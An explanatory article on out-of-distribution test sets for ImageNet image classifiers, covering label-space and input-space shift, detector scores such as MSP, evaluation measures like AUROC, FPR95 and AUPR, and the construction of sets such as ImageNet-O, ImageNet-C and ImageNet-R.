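# Label-space-shifted and input-space-shifted out-of-distribution test sets for image classifiers

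## What are label-space shift and input-space shift?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one name from a list fixed before training. Its developers train it on many labelled pictures of each item on the list, then measure how often it is right on pictures they held back from training. This accuracy is a fair guide to later performance as long as the later pictures resemble the training ones, but often they don't. A user may submit a picture of something that is not on the list, in which case every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Or the picture may show a listed thing in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon or a badly blurred photograph, in which case the classifier may still be right. Machine-learning researchers call both pictures out-of-distribution (OOD), because neither comes from the distribution that supplied the training data. They use separate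 test sets for label-space shift, where the thing pictured is not on the list, and input-space shift, where a listed thing appears in an unfamiliar form.

### A classifier with 1,000 possible answers

Most of those test sets take ImageNet as their reference point. ImageNet is a collection of photographs organised according to WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 concepts as of August 2014. The organisers of a yearly competition selected a subset of 1,000 concepts, and the 2012 edition of that subset became the standard one. It has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images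 and 100,000 test images. Researchers call the subset ImageNet-1k and the full collection ImageNet-21k, or sometimes ImageNet-22k.

The 1,000 classes are a somewhat arbitrary sample of visible things. Russakovsky and colleagues recount that in the first year the organisers drew concepts at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. Later they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", which has no clear outline to draw a box around, and in 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Throughout, no class could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. The list includes violin but not viola, and triceratops but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Nearly 21,000 concepts in the parent collection are not on the list, though some of these are only broader or narrower names for things that are.

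A classifier trained on ImageNet-1k computes 1,000 raw scores for an image, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities add up to one over the known classes (the classes the classifier was trained to choose among), so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores. For example, softmax turns scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If every score were 4 lower, all three classes would match the image much less well, but the percentages would be the same.

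So a high probability for "triceratops" means that the image matched triceratops better than the other 999 classes, but it may still be a terrible match. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, add that small differences in the logits can become large differences in probability because the exponential function grows so quickly. When they gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top prediction had an average probability of 91%.

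### Three pictures

Suppose this ImageNet-1k classifier receives three pictures. The first is an ordinary photograph of a museum model of a triceratops. Triceratops is a known class and the training set contains similar photographs, so nothing has shifted. The second is a pencil sketch of the same model. The right answer is still "triceratops", which the classifier can give, but the sketch lacks the colours and textures that the classifier learned from photographs, so it may well answer something else. The third is a photograph of a *T. rex* model from the next room, taken with the same camera and lighting. This picture may look closer to the training data than the sketch does, but *T. rex* is not a known class, so even the nearest label, "triceratops", would be wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses the triceratops and *T. rex* to show how closely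 an object outside the known classes can resemble one inside them.

In symbols, let *x* stand for an image and *y* for its true class, and write p for the distribution behind the training data and q for the one behind the test data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give a definition of each shift that fits the pictures above:

- Under label-space shift, the set of classes in the test data and the set of classes in the training data have no member in common. Hence p(y) = 0 for every class y in the test data.
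- Under input-space shift, p(x) ≠ q(x) but p(y|x) = q(y|x). Different images turn up, and the right label for any given image stays what it was.

Strictly speaking, only a distribution can shift, but it is convenient to apply the terms to single images too. A label-shifted image belongs to none of the known classes, while an input-shifted image belongs to one of them but looks different from the training images. A pencil sketch of the *T. rex* would differ in both ways, but it counts as label-shifted because any class the classifier predicts for it would be wrong.

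Input-space shift comes in degrees. Blur, for example, can increase continuously from a sharp photograph to an unrecognizable one, and the classifier starts to fail somewhere in that range. Label-space shift is binary, since a class is either in the training set or not, but what counts as a new class for a classifier also depends on what it learned from the training classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles and then shown a cat. The cat belongs to a new class, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unusual example of a class it has learned. The problem is smaller with 1,000 finely divided classes, but it remains.

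### The names

Hendrycks and colleagues built two ImageNet test sets, one for each shift. They describe ImageNet-A as a test of classification when the "input data distribution shifts" and ImageNet-O as a test of detection when the "label distribution shifts". ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unretouched photographs of known classes that a standard network misclassified, so input-space shift does not require cartoons or artificial blur. To check that these photographs differ from ImageNet's, the team computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as a neural network encodes them. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet-1k, such as "photosphere" and "verdigris", that the same kind of network mistook for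 known classes with high confidence.

The terms "label-space-shifted" and "input-space-shifted" come from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which sorts existing test sets into these two groups as part of its argument for rejecting any image the classifier gets wrong. The label-space-shifted group contains ImageNet-O and four older collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The input-space-shifted group contains ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur and compression to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which gathers art, cartoons, graffiti and sketches of ImageNet classes.

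Most papers call label-space shift "semantic shift" and input-space shift "covariate shift", *covariate* being the statistician's word for an input variable. Related fields have other terms for the label side. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that novelty detection is also called "novel class detection", and that open-set recognition means classifying the known classes correctly while detecting members of what its literature calls "unknown unknown classes". Their survey also divides anomalies into sensory and semantic, which correspond to input-space and label-space shift.

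### What statisticians mean by label shift

Label-space shift is also called "label shift", which causes confusion because statisticians already used that term for a shift in which the classes stay the same and only their frequencies change.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, explain label shift with a pneumonia predictor. A hospital trains the predictor on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and finds in January that it is flagging 5% of them. The disease still looks the same on an X-ray, so p(x|y) = q(x|y), but q(y) differs from p(y). This is nearly the reverse of covariate shift, because the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray also changes. Suppose a certain shadow is 40 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. When 0.1% of patients have the disease, a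 patient with the shadow has about a 4% chance of having it. When 5% do, the chance is about 68%.

To repair the predictor, Lipton and colleagues estimate the ratio q(y)/p(y) for each class and weight the training examples by it. If the true rate of pneumonia had gone from 0.1% to 5%, its ratio would be 50. They explicitly assume that every class in the test data also occurs in the training data, because otherwise the ratio would have a zero in its denominator. Label-space shift violates this assumption, so a paper on correcting for "label shift" may not help with classes missing from the training data, such as *T. rex*.

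Class frequencies can change and a new class can appear in the same problem. In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) let the known diseases change in frequency while a new one, COVID-19 in their example, appears. Each known disease keeps its appearance, and the new class has probability zero in the training data. If its probability were also zero in the test data, this would be ordinary statistical label shift. They show that working out the new disease's share of the test data requires at least some region of possible images where the disease never appears. They also have a collection of unlabelled images from the new setting, which makes their task easier than deciding about a single image from an unknown class without having seen others like it.

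### Definitions that disagree

Published formal definitions of these shifts are inconsistent, even though the distinction is simple to put into words. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift only by the inequality p(y) ≠ q(y). The paper then discusses unseen classes, but the inequality also holds for the hospital in January, where there are none. *COOkeD* (2025) starts from the same inequality and adds the requirement that new classes appear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats label shift as a type of semantic shift, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps covariate, semantic and label shift separate. Keeping them separate is the clearest approach, because changes in class frequencies and the appearance of new classes require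 different fixes.

These are mostly loose wording, but Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky have a deeper conflict with *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), which defines semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed. That definition cannot correctly describe any real test set of new classes, although it has the appeal of mirroring covariate shift, where p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays fixed.

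The distribution of images, p(x), is the sum of p(y) times p(x|y) over all classes y. Replacing every class therefore changes p(x) too, unless the new classes look exactly like the old ones. For example, p(x) changes if the test data includes photographs of *T. rex* and the training data has none. If people can reliably tell the new classes from the known ones by eye, the two distributions of images do not overlap at all. Yang, Zhou and colleagues make the general point in their survey that a shift in p(y) "naturally triggers" a shift in p(x), and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) repeats it.

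The fixed-p(x) condition could hold if someone took the same pictures and gave them new labels, for instance by relabelling photographs of violins as violas. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky came across this pair while assembling a test set of new classes. They left such classes out as a likely source of labelling errors, because people can hardly tell the two instruments apart without seeing them side by side. Careful builders of test sets therefore try to avoid the one situation that satisfies the condition. Detection would also fail in that situation, because a program that sees only the image cannot separate two groups that contain the same images.

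Wang and colleagues presumably intend something weaker. To isolate semantic shift in their experiments, they take the unseen classes from ImageNet-21k, whose photographs were collected from the same sources by the same procedure as those of ImageNet-1k. This keeps the style of the pictures, meaning everything apart from what they show, roughly fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe the aim for ImageNet-O as changing the labels while keeping "non-semantic factors" similar. This goal is sensible but hard to express mathematically, because no agreed formula splits an image into content and style.

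The formula for input-space shift also has a weakness. If the training set contains no pencil sketches, then p(x) = 0 for a pencil sketch, and p(y|x) is undefined there, so it cannot stay the same. Garg and colleagues criticize the literature on adapting classifiers to new settings because most of the theory assumes that the test images fall within the range of the training images, while benchmark-driven work breaks this assumption and relies on "some intuitive notion of semantic equivalence across domains". For ImageNet, the intuition is that a person would call both the photograph and the sketch a triceratops. So the usable test for either shift is whether the image's true class, as a competent person would name it, is among the known classes.

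### Detectors and how to score them

A classifier with a softmax output always predicts one of its known classes, so researchers add a detector that can reject images. The detector computes a score s(x) for each image and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) ≥ τ, the system accepts the image and outputs the classifier's prediction; otherwise, it rejects the image. In new-class detection, the traditional task, the detector should reject label-shifted images and accept every image of a known class.

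The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest of the class probabilities the classifier has already computed. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, in the paper that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". MSP is a poor measure of confidence, but it ranks images quite well. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave it scene photographs from SUN. The average MSP on the scenes was 72%, far too high for pictures that fit none of the ten classes, but a random CIFAR-10 test image still outscored a random scene 95% of the time.

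That 95% is an AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the most common measure of a detector. The curve plots the share of images rightly accepted against the share wrongly accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random image that should be accepted scores above a random image that should be rejected, with a tie counted as half (*In or Out?*, 2023). Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. Every detector would get exactly 50% if p(x) really stayed fixed under semantic shift. The AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on the ratio of known to new images in the test.

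A deployed system needs a threshold, and the usual companion measure, FPR95, supplies one. The threshold τ is chosen so that the detector accepts 95% of the images it should accept. FPR95 is the share of images it should reject but wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used the measure in this form, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses it the same way.

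Ten invented scores are enough to compute both. The detector is MSP on an ImageNet-1k classifier, and the task is new-class detection.

| MSP | Image | The detector should |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | photograph of a triceratops model | accept |
| 0.95 | photograph of an ostrich | accept |
| 0.93 | photograph of a *T. rex* model | reject |
| 0.90 | photograph of a violin | accept |
| 0.72 | photograph of a scuba diver | accept |
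| 0.60 | verdigris on copper | reject |
| 0.50 | the sun's photosphere | reject |
| 0.45 | pencil sketch of a triceratops | accept |
| 0.40 | a capacitor | reject |
| 0.30 | a fried egg | reject |

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one image to accept and one to reject, in which the image to accept has the higher score. With five images of each kind, there are 25 pairs. The triceratops photograph and the ostrich each score higher than all five images to reject. The violin and the diver each score higher than all of them except the *T. rex*, which adds 4 pairs each. The sketch scores higher than only two, the capacitor and the egg. The total is 20 out of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 80%.

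For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the images that should be accepted. There are only five here, so it must accept all of them, and τ drops to 0.45, the score of the sketch. (On the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, the detector could reject up to 2,500.) At 0.45, the detector also accepts the *T. rex*, the verdigris and the photosphere. These are three of the five images it should reject, so the FPR95 is 60%.

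One input-shifted image, the sketch, accounts for most of the detector's poor results. Removing it from the table raises the AUROC to 18 out of 20 (90%), raises the threshold to 0.72, and lowers FPR95 to 20%. Keeping it but counting it as an image the detector should reject, because it looks nothing like the training data, gives an AUROC of 22 out of 24 (about 92%) and an FPR95 of one in six (about 17%). The detector and the scores it gives the images are the same in all three versions.

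## How were the label-shifted test sets made?

To test new-class detection on a real classifier, researchers need thousands of images that show none of its known classes. For ImageNet-1k, they have mostly taken these images from existing datasets. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) used four datasets built for recognising species, scenes and textures, and kept only the concepts they judged absent from ImageNet-1k. Hendrycks and colleagues instead built ImageNet-O specifically to test detectors, by searching the parts of ImageNet outside ImageNet-1k for images that fool a classifier.

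| Test set | Purpose of the original dataset | Part that became the test set | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | telling species apart | 110 plant classes out of 5,089 classes | 10,000 |
| SUN | recognising scenes | 50 of 397 scene categories | 10,000 |
| Places | recognising scenes | 50 of 365 scene categories | 10,000 |
| Textures | describing textures | everything | 5,640 |
| ImageNet-O | testing detectors | images outside ImageNet-1k that fooled a ResNet-50 | 2,000 |

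The first four names are ambiguous because each also refers to the full dataset. When a paper on ImageNet detectors reports a result on "iNaturalist", the name nearly always refers to the 10,000 plant photographs.

### Plants, landscapes and textures

Before 2021, most work on detectors used classifiers for tiny images, such as the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR. Huang and Li doubted that the results would hold for large photographs and long lists of classes. To check, they trained classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and measured the average FPR95 of MSP. It rose from about 17% with 50 known classes to about 77% with all 1,000. They therefore wanted test sets of high-resolution images that covered varied subjects but contained no concept from ImageNet-1k.

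The iNaturalist photographs come from a website where naturalists post pictures of the plants and animals they find, and other users help identify them. When enough users agree on the species, the site marks the record as "research-grade". In *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) took the research-grade records of October 2016 and kept only species that at least 20 different people had photographed, which left about 859,000 images. They wanted a hard classification problem, with very unequal numbers of pictures per species and some species that look almost identical, such as two ladybirds that differ in having two spots or seven. The best single model they tried identified the species correctly about two-thirds of the time.

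Huang and Li chose 110 of the 2,101 plant classes by hand and drew 10,000 images from them at random. Plants are a sensible choice because ImageNet-1k has few of them, but many dog breeds and, by the count of Van Horn and colleagues, about 60 bird species. The supplement to *MOS* lists the chosen classes by Latin name only. They include the dandelion, the raspberry, two violets and the avocado tree, which counts as new even though guacamole is an ImageNet class. A detector has to reject both violets but doesn't have to tell them apart, so the fine distinctions that made the original dataset difficult don't matter here.

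SUN (Scene UNderstanding) and Places are image collections for scene recognition, where a program names the kind of place in a picture instead of an object in it. Some of their categories also occur in ImageNet-1k, which includes a few scenes, such as "valley" and "volcano". Huang and Li kept 50 nature-related categories that they found only in SUN, such as forest and iceberg, and 50 categories from Places that they did not find in ImageNet-1k.

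The two lists share 38 of their 50 names, including badlands, rice paddy, ice floe and wheat field, and the single "waterfall" category in Places corresponds to three types of waterfall in SUN. Among the categories they don't share, one list includes bayou and catacomb, and the other includes tundra and igloo. Papers usually report the average over all four borrowed sets, so natural landscapes make up half of that average.

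Textures is the Describable Textures Dataset, which Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Describing Textures in the Wild*. They selected 47 English words that describe a surface's appearance rather than its material, and downloaded 5,640 images from the internet to illustrate them. *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015) notes that marble, for example, can be veined, stratified and cracked at the same time.

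Huang and Li used all of Textures. Its labels are mostly adjectives and ImageNet's are nouns, so the two lists have few obvious duplicates. But this is weak evidence that the images contain no known class, because a label like "cracked" doesn't identify the cracked object. The other three sets have a milder form of the same problem. Huang and Li selected categories by name and then sampled images at random within them, and later audits found known-class objects among the images. Some of the names are also ambiguous, such as "corn field", which is on both scene lists even though corn is an ImageNet class.

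### Filtering for images that fool a classifier

In 2019, two years before *MOS*, Hendrycks and colleagues objected to testing ImageNet detectors on borrowed test sets such as Textures, scenes from Places and synthetic blobs. These images differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their class, and a detector can recognise some of them from small patches of pixels alone. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to change the classes and little else. They also wanted difficult images, which they found by adversarial filtering, where they ran a large pool of images through a model and kept those it got wrong. A similar procedure for known classes produced ImageNet-A.

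For ImageNet-O the procedure had four steps:

1. Download ImageNet-21k and delete everything that belongs to ImageNet-1k. What remains has much the same style as the training images.
2. Give each remaining image to a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet-1k.
3. Keep the images for which its MSP is high, and discard the rest.
4. Pick out the visually clear images by hand. Graduate students did this over several months, after memorising the class list so that they would notice when an image fitted a known class as well.

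The images that the detector should accept also come from a smaller pool than usual. Hendrycks and colleagues used validation images from only 200 of the 1,000 known classes. Each class has 50 validation images, so the test set has 10,000 images to accept, along with 2,000 to reject.

The third step has a large effect on the results. In the example with ten invented scores at the end of the previous section, the detector had an AUROC of 80%. Suppose we keep only the label-shifted images with an MSP above 0.9. Of the five, only the *T. rex* remains, at 0.93. Two of the five images the detector should accept, the triceratops photograph and the ostrich, score higher than the *T. rex*, so the AUROC falls to 40%. None of the detector's scores has changed, but it now looks worse than guessing because the filter removed the four label-shifted images that it handled best.

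The same thing happened to the real ResNet-50. It scored 16.2% on ImageNet-O in the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues used, where guessing would score 16.67%. This score is weak evidence of how often a ResNet-50 is overconfident on new classes in general, because the builders had removed the images on which it wasn't overconfident.

Filtering also makes comparisons between models unfair. Some of the ResNet-50's confident mistakes are peculiar to it, and others are mistakes that most networks would make. Another network of equal quality shares only the second sort, so it should do better on ImageNet-O simply because nobody selected the images against it. Networks with a similar design and the same training data are likely to share more of the mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested many models, all with MSP as the detector:

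| Model | Type | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | smaller relative of the filter model | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50 | same design as the filter model | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | larger relative | 18.0% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | other convolutional network | 15.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | other convolutional network | 16.1% |
| VGG-16 | other convolutional network | 16.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | ResNet with redesigned blocks | 23.9% |
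| DeiT-base | transformer | 24.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the images transfer, meaning that they also fool models not used in the filtering. The results in the table support this, since three networks from other families do no better than chance. It is less clear why DeiT-base does best. A transformer works quite differently from a ResNet, so the filtering may have hurt it less, but DeiT-base is also a stronger model and may be better at detecting new classes. ImageNet-O can't separate the two explanations, because its images were selected in a way that gives any model other than the filter model an advantage.

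The filter used MSP, so another detector score computed on the same ResNet-50 might also look better only because it ranks the images differently. This didn't happen in the original experiments. The highest raw logit did slightly worse than MSP across more than ten models, a separately trained confidence output scored 14.3%, and the ResNet-50 scored 16.2% when it was also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated.

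ImageNet-O's images come from ImageNet-21k, so a model trained on the full collection has already seen them with their correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against testing such models because the task becomes "trivial". Their own experiment suggests that "trivial" is too strong, since training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k raised its score only from 16.2% to 21.9%. The advice is still right, because nobody can say how much of that gain comes from having seen the test images.

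### Why ImageNet-O came with a different measure

The percentages in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). For ImageNet-O, recall is the share of label-shifted images that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected images that are label-shifted. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, and a perfect detector has an area of 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues made the label-shifted group the smaller one because anomalies are rarer than ordinary images, and precision depends on this imbalance while AUROC does not. Suppose a detector rejects half of the 2,000 label-shifted images and a tenth of the 10,000 known ones. It rejects 1,000 of each, so half of its rejections are correct and precision is 50%. If the test had only 2,000 known images, the same detector would reject 200 of them, and precision would be 83%. The ROC curve is the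 same in both cases.

A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of label-shifted images in the test, whatever its threshold. That share is 2,000 out of 12,000, or 16.67%, so an AUPR of 24.8% is better than guessing but still very poor.

AUPR values from different papers are often not comparable. The supplement to *MOS* reports an AUPR of 97.2% for MSP on iNaturalist, much higher than the 16.2% above. The supplement's figures only make sense if Huang and Li computed precision for the accepted images instead of the rejected ones. Their test has 50,000 known images and 10,000 plants, so guessing would then give 83%. One of their detectors has an AUPR of 81% on iNaturalist, slightly below guessing, and its AUROC is also slightly below guessing.

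### Results from 2021 and 2026

Huang and Li published the first results on the four borrowed subsets in 2021, together with a new detector, also called MOS. It sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gives each group an extra answer, "others". An image that gets a high probability of "others" in every group is probably from a new class. The comparison included these detectors:

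- The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Unlike MSP, it falls when every logit falls by the same amount.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal description of an image (its features) lies from the average for the nearest known class.
- KL matching compares the 1,000 output probabilities with the typical pattern for each known class.

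All of them used the same pretrained network, a 101-layer relative of ResNet-50. The table gives each detector's FPR95 (lower is better).

| Detector (2021) | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.7% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Energy | 64.9% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 80.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 52.2% |
| KL matching | 27.4% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 49.7% |
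| MOS | 9.3% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 60.4% |

MOS had the best average by a wide margin, but the detectors' ranking depends heavily on the test set. Mahalanobis is the worst of the five on iNaturalist but the second best on Textures, where MOS is third. The rankings on SUN and Places are almost identical, as one would expect from their lists of categories.

Recent numbers are much better. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare more than twenty detectors on a ResNet-50. They use OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that includes iNaturalist and Textures among its tests for ImageNet but leaves out SUN, Places and ImageNet-O. It also has two sets, NINCO and SSB-Hard, whose classes are closer in meaning to the known ones. A selection of the FPR95 results:

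| Detector (2026) | iNaturalist | Textures | NINCO | SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.3% | 60.9% | 56.9% | 74.5% |
| Energy | 31.3% | 45.8% | 60.6% | 76.5% |
| ViM | 30.7% | 10.5% | 62.3% | 80.4% |
| SCALE | 9.5% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 68.3% |
| RAS | 17.0% | 29.4% | 52.2% | 77.7% |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie from the directions in which the training images' features vary most. SCALE and RAS adjust the features before computing the energy score. SCALE multiplies all the features by a single factor, which depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones. RAS, the new method in the paper, keeps the features' order but replaces their values with averages from the training images.

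The difference between the two tables is a poor measure of five years of progress because the network and test setup also changed, which can improve results as much as a new detector can. MSP uses the same formula in both tables, yet its FPR95 on iNaturalist is 20 points lower in the later one. The SCALE figures also depend on a setting that has to be tuned on examples of label-shifted images, and Guglielmo and Masana report its best configuration. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer and more accurate classifier, SCALE's AUROC averaged over the five OpenOOD sets drops from 90% to 65%. SCALE's formula assumes that no feature is negative, which is true of a ResNet-50 but not of ConvNeXt.

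SCALE's 9.5% on iNaturalist corresponds to an AUROC of 98%, so on this network it can separate photographs of 110 kinds of plants from ImageNet photographs. This doesn't show that it would detect an arbitrary new class. ImageNet photographs tend to be clear close-ups of an object, whereas a marsh or a patch of cracked surface often has no main object, so a detector could do well on SUN, Places and Textures by detecting that difference alone. ViM's results are consistent with this, since it accepts only about a tenth of Textures but four-fifths of SSB-Hard, which is more than plain MSP accepts. Even SCALE, the best of the five on SSB-Hard, accepts more than two-thirds of its images.

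## How were the input-shifted test sets made?

Every image in an input-shifted test set belongs to one of the known classes, so accuracy is the natural measure, and most of the people who built these sets intended to measure only that. Researchers who work on detectors began using the sets later. Zhu and colleagues, who did so in 2022, note that these images are usually used to evaluate robustness and "domain generalization", which means classifying images correctly despite an unfamiliar style or setting.

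ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of photographs that already had labels, and the alterations leave the objects and backgrounds as they were. ImageNet-R contains newly collected pictures, which are more varied but need checking by hand.

### Damaging ImageNet's own photographs

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that imitate 15 common kinds of damage, which they call corruptions. These fall into four groups:

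- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, the coloured specks that bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly) and zoom (the camera moves rapidly towards the object).
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

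Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, from negligible to severe. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied every corruption at every severity to the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, making 75 versions of each photograph and 3.75 million test images in total. They varied the corruptions randomly where possible; for example, each image has its own fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

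Hendrycks and Dietterich aimed to measure average performance on corruptions that weren't designed to fool the classifier, whereas researchers studying adversarial examples look for the smallest change that causes a mistake. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because this makes a classifier look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations.

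### Corruption error, with and without the clean error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise, averaged over the five severities, but only 56.5% under changes in brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's instead of using the plain average error over all 75 versions.

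For one corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be a classifier's error rates at the five severities and E₀ its error rate on the clean photographs. Let A₀ to A₅ be the same figures for AlexNet. The corruption error (CE) is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and a worse network can exceed that. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error at every severity:

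relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)]

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions. (The published formula lacks the inner brackets, but the published scores only come out right with them.)

On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a CE of 80% for a ResNet-50, so its average error must be about 0.80 × 88.6%, or 70.9%.

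| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean photographs | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error with Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Increase | 45.1 points | 47.0 points |

The relative CE is 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. The ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy photographs only because its error on clean photographs is lower. Noise adds slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's.

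The same thing happens over all 15 corruptions. Going from AlexNet to ResNet-50 lowers the mCE from 100% to 76.7% but raises the relative mCE from 100% to 105.0%. The mCE depends on both how well a network recognises ordinary photographs and how well it copes with damage, while the relative mCE measures only the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruption itself had "barely changed". Some other designs did improve it. A DenseNet-121 has a higher error rate on clean photographs (25.6%) than a ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

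The relative mCE is a bad score to use alone, since a classifier with poor clean accuracy can't lose much more when images are corrupted. One that got every image wrong would have a perfect relative mCE of 0%, even though its mCE would be about 129%. The relative mCE also gives a lot of weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled well. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17.2 points, so each point that another network loses to JPEG counts about 2.6 times as much as a point lost to Gaussian noise. The ResNet-50 loses about 23 points to JPEG, half of what it loses to Gaussian noise, but its relative CE for JPEG is 132%.

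The ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it should not be read as an error rate. Multiplying each of the ResNet-50's CEs by the matching AlexNet error gives an average error of about 61%. Some later papers avoid the confusion by leaving AlexNet out. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports plain accuracy averaged over 19 corruptions, which evidently include the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. Comparing two ImageNet-C results therefore requires knowing which score each one uses and how many corruptions it covers.

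### Paintings, toys and tattoos

ImageNet contains few drawings because its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." To make ImageNet-R (R for renditions), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, instead collected 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as art, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys and video-game graphics. People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly as in photographs, whereas ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, which most renditions change.

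The team searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, picked out the results that were renditions of a lighthouse. Graduate students then removed images with a wrong label or more than one label. The team also added the drawings from an older test set, ImageNet-Sketch, except for mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class whose images were wrong.

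The test set has only 200 classes for three reasons. Renditions of some classes, such as radiators, are harder to find than renditions of others, such as strawberries. Some classes would be very hard to check, since annotators would have to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Leaving out such similar classes also makes a classifier's mistakes more likely to be serious.

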